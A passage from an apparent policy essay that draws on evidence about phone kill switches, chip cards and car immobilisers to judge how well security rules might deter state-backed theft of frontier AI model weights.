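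Other cities had less success. According to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, iPhone thefts fell by only 11 per cent in Oakland and 17 per cent in Austin, and rose by 32 per cent in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, who had campaigned for kill switches, suggested that thieves still took the risk because older iPhones did not lock by default and locked ones could be sold for parts.

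The figures from after the law are no easier to interpret. ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017) reports that smartphone robberies in the city fell by 22 per cent between 2015 and 2016. But property crime there fell by 9 per cent in the same period, according to a news report carried by MacSurfer (2017). The law and anything else that affected phones in particular would account for the difference of about 13 percentage points.

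A British study came closer to a fair test. The Behavioural Insights Team, working with the Home Office, used London police records from August 2012 to January 2014 to calculate how likely thieves were to take each phone model compared with the average. This helps separate the effect of a phone's security from citywide changes in crime. The team concluded that manufacturers' security features had reduced theft, but its data covered only about four months after Activation Lock appeared. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of a kill-switch law by comparing places with one to similar places without one.

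### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy almost useless. Chip cards therefore lower p for counterfeiters but don't stop someone from typing a stolen card number into a website.

In Britain, fraudsters responded to chip cards by turning to other kinds of theft. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that losses from counterfeit cards halved between 2010 and 2017, to £24 million, while total card fraud rose by 55 per cent. Most of the increase came from lost or stolen cards and from purchases made online, by phone or by post. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would probably have happened without chips.

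Banks later added checks to online payments, such as one-time passcodes. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows what has happened since 2016:

| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses from counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Losses from remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Cases of remote-purchase fraud | 1.4 million | 3.2 million |
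| Average loss per remote-purchase case | £300 | £132 |
| All card fraud per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Criminals now trick people into revealing their passcodes. They get less from each fraud, so R has fallen, but they commit more than twice as many. They also persuade victims to send money themselves. People lost £576 million this way in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes the same change across Europe, where stronger checks still work against the fraud they were meant to stop but criminals increasingly manipulate the payer.

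In Australia, card companies began in 2013 and 2014 to make shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. According to King, counterfeit fraud rose in the meantime because thieves could still use copied cards at the machines, then fell in 2017 to its lowest level since the move to chips began. A rule for AI labs that covered their main data centres two years before their backup sites could have the same problem.

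Chip cards in the United States left a gap because they still had magnetic stripes. A thief could make a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal would read the stripe instead. By 2022, nearly 90 per cent of in-person payments with ordinary debit cards used a chip card at a chip terminal. Yet Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found that counterfeit fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks was 9.1 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2021, almost the same as in 2015. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on these networks, which did not require a PIN.

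Online debit fraud did not surge in the United States after the change, though it had in many other countries. In a second Kansas City Fed briefing, Hayashi suggests that fraudsters had little reason to move online because in-person fraud was still easy, and that American shops and banks already had better online defences than other countries had when they introduced chips. King had expected the United States to follow Britain and France, because in-person card fraud fell and remote fraud rose between 2015 and 2016. But his figures covered only one year, and Hayashi's later debit-card figures don't show the same pattern.

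The card figures are weaker causal evidence than the Dutch studies because chip cards spread through whole countries, leaving no good comparison group. They are still the clearest warning about displacement, because a thief can copy a card number, like a file of weights, without taking it from its owner.

### How far the comparisons apply to model weights

Many people steal cars and phones, and most have little to gain from any one theft. Some are always close to giving up, so even a modest fall in p will deter a few. Only a handful of states could mount a top-priority operation against a frontier lab, and any of them may value the weights so highly that a similar fall would not deter it. The weak effect of immobilisers on thefts of executive cars suggests that a security rule would deter opportunistic criminals more than well-funded professionals.

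States would also learn more slowly from failure than car thieves, who found out about immobilisers by trying thousands of cars. A state that expects a 30 per cent chance of success at Calder AI should expect two failures in a row about half the time, so it would learn little from two failures, even if the real chance had fallen to 5 per cent. Ten failures in a row would give it good reason to reconsider, because at 30 per cent that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Publicity therefore matters more for labs than it did for cars.

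A mandate could cover every frontier AI lab more easily than every car, because there are few such labs. Immobilisers took about twenty years to reach almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars, because the rule applied only to new ones. A government could require all its frontier labs to comply within a few years, which would leave thieves fewer unprotected targets in that country.

Thieves can put far more effort into each of a few valuable targets, such as model weights, than anyone would put into stealing one car. Van Ours and Vollaard warn that requiring the same device everywhere encourages offenders to concentrate on defeating it. Car thieves took about ten years to do so, and a state might be quicker. A lab standard that specified an outcome instead of a particular device would reduce this risk, because labs could meet it in different ways.

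A hidden tracer for stolen weights would also work differently from LoJack. If one lab in five had a tracer and thieves didn't know which, a state that robbed a single lab would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing one with a tracer. The workshop that handles 100 cars is much more likely to encounter a tracker, even though a far smaller share of cars have them. Labs would therefore have to adopt tracers much more widely than drivers adopted LoJack to deter a thief who needs only one model.

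Car owners notice when their cars are stolen, so the Dutch researchers had reliable records. A lab may never notice that somebody has copied a file. Even if labs noticed every attempt, five labs would give researchers very little data. If a rule cut attempts from 20 a year to 15, about the same percentage drop as in Dutch burglary, nobody could distinguish the effect from ordinary yearly variation.

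Victims of the other crimes can also recover in ways that a lab can't. Police may return a stolen car, and a bank can cancel a card number within minutes. When thieves defeated the immobiliser and stole some cars, manufacturers could improve the next version. A lab that learns of a weakness from the theft of its best model can protect only later models.

For the same reason, a given reduction in attempts may prevent less of the harm from weight theft than from car theft. If car thefts fall by 40 per cent, 40 per cent of the people who would have lost their cars keep them. With weights, most of the harm may come from the first successful theft. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a rule reduces the number of attempts by 40 per cent. If thieves would otherwise have made ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 40 to 26 per cent. If they would have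 made sixty, it falls only from 95 to 84 per cent.
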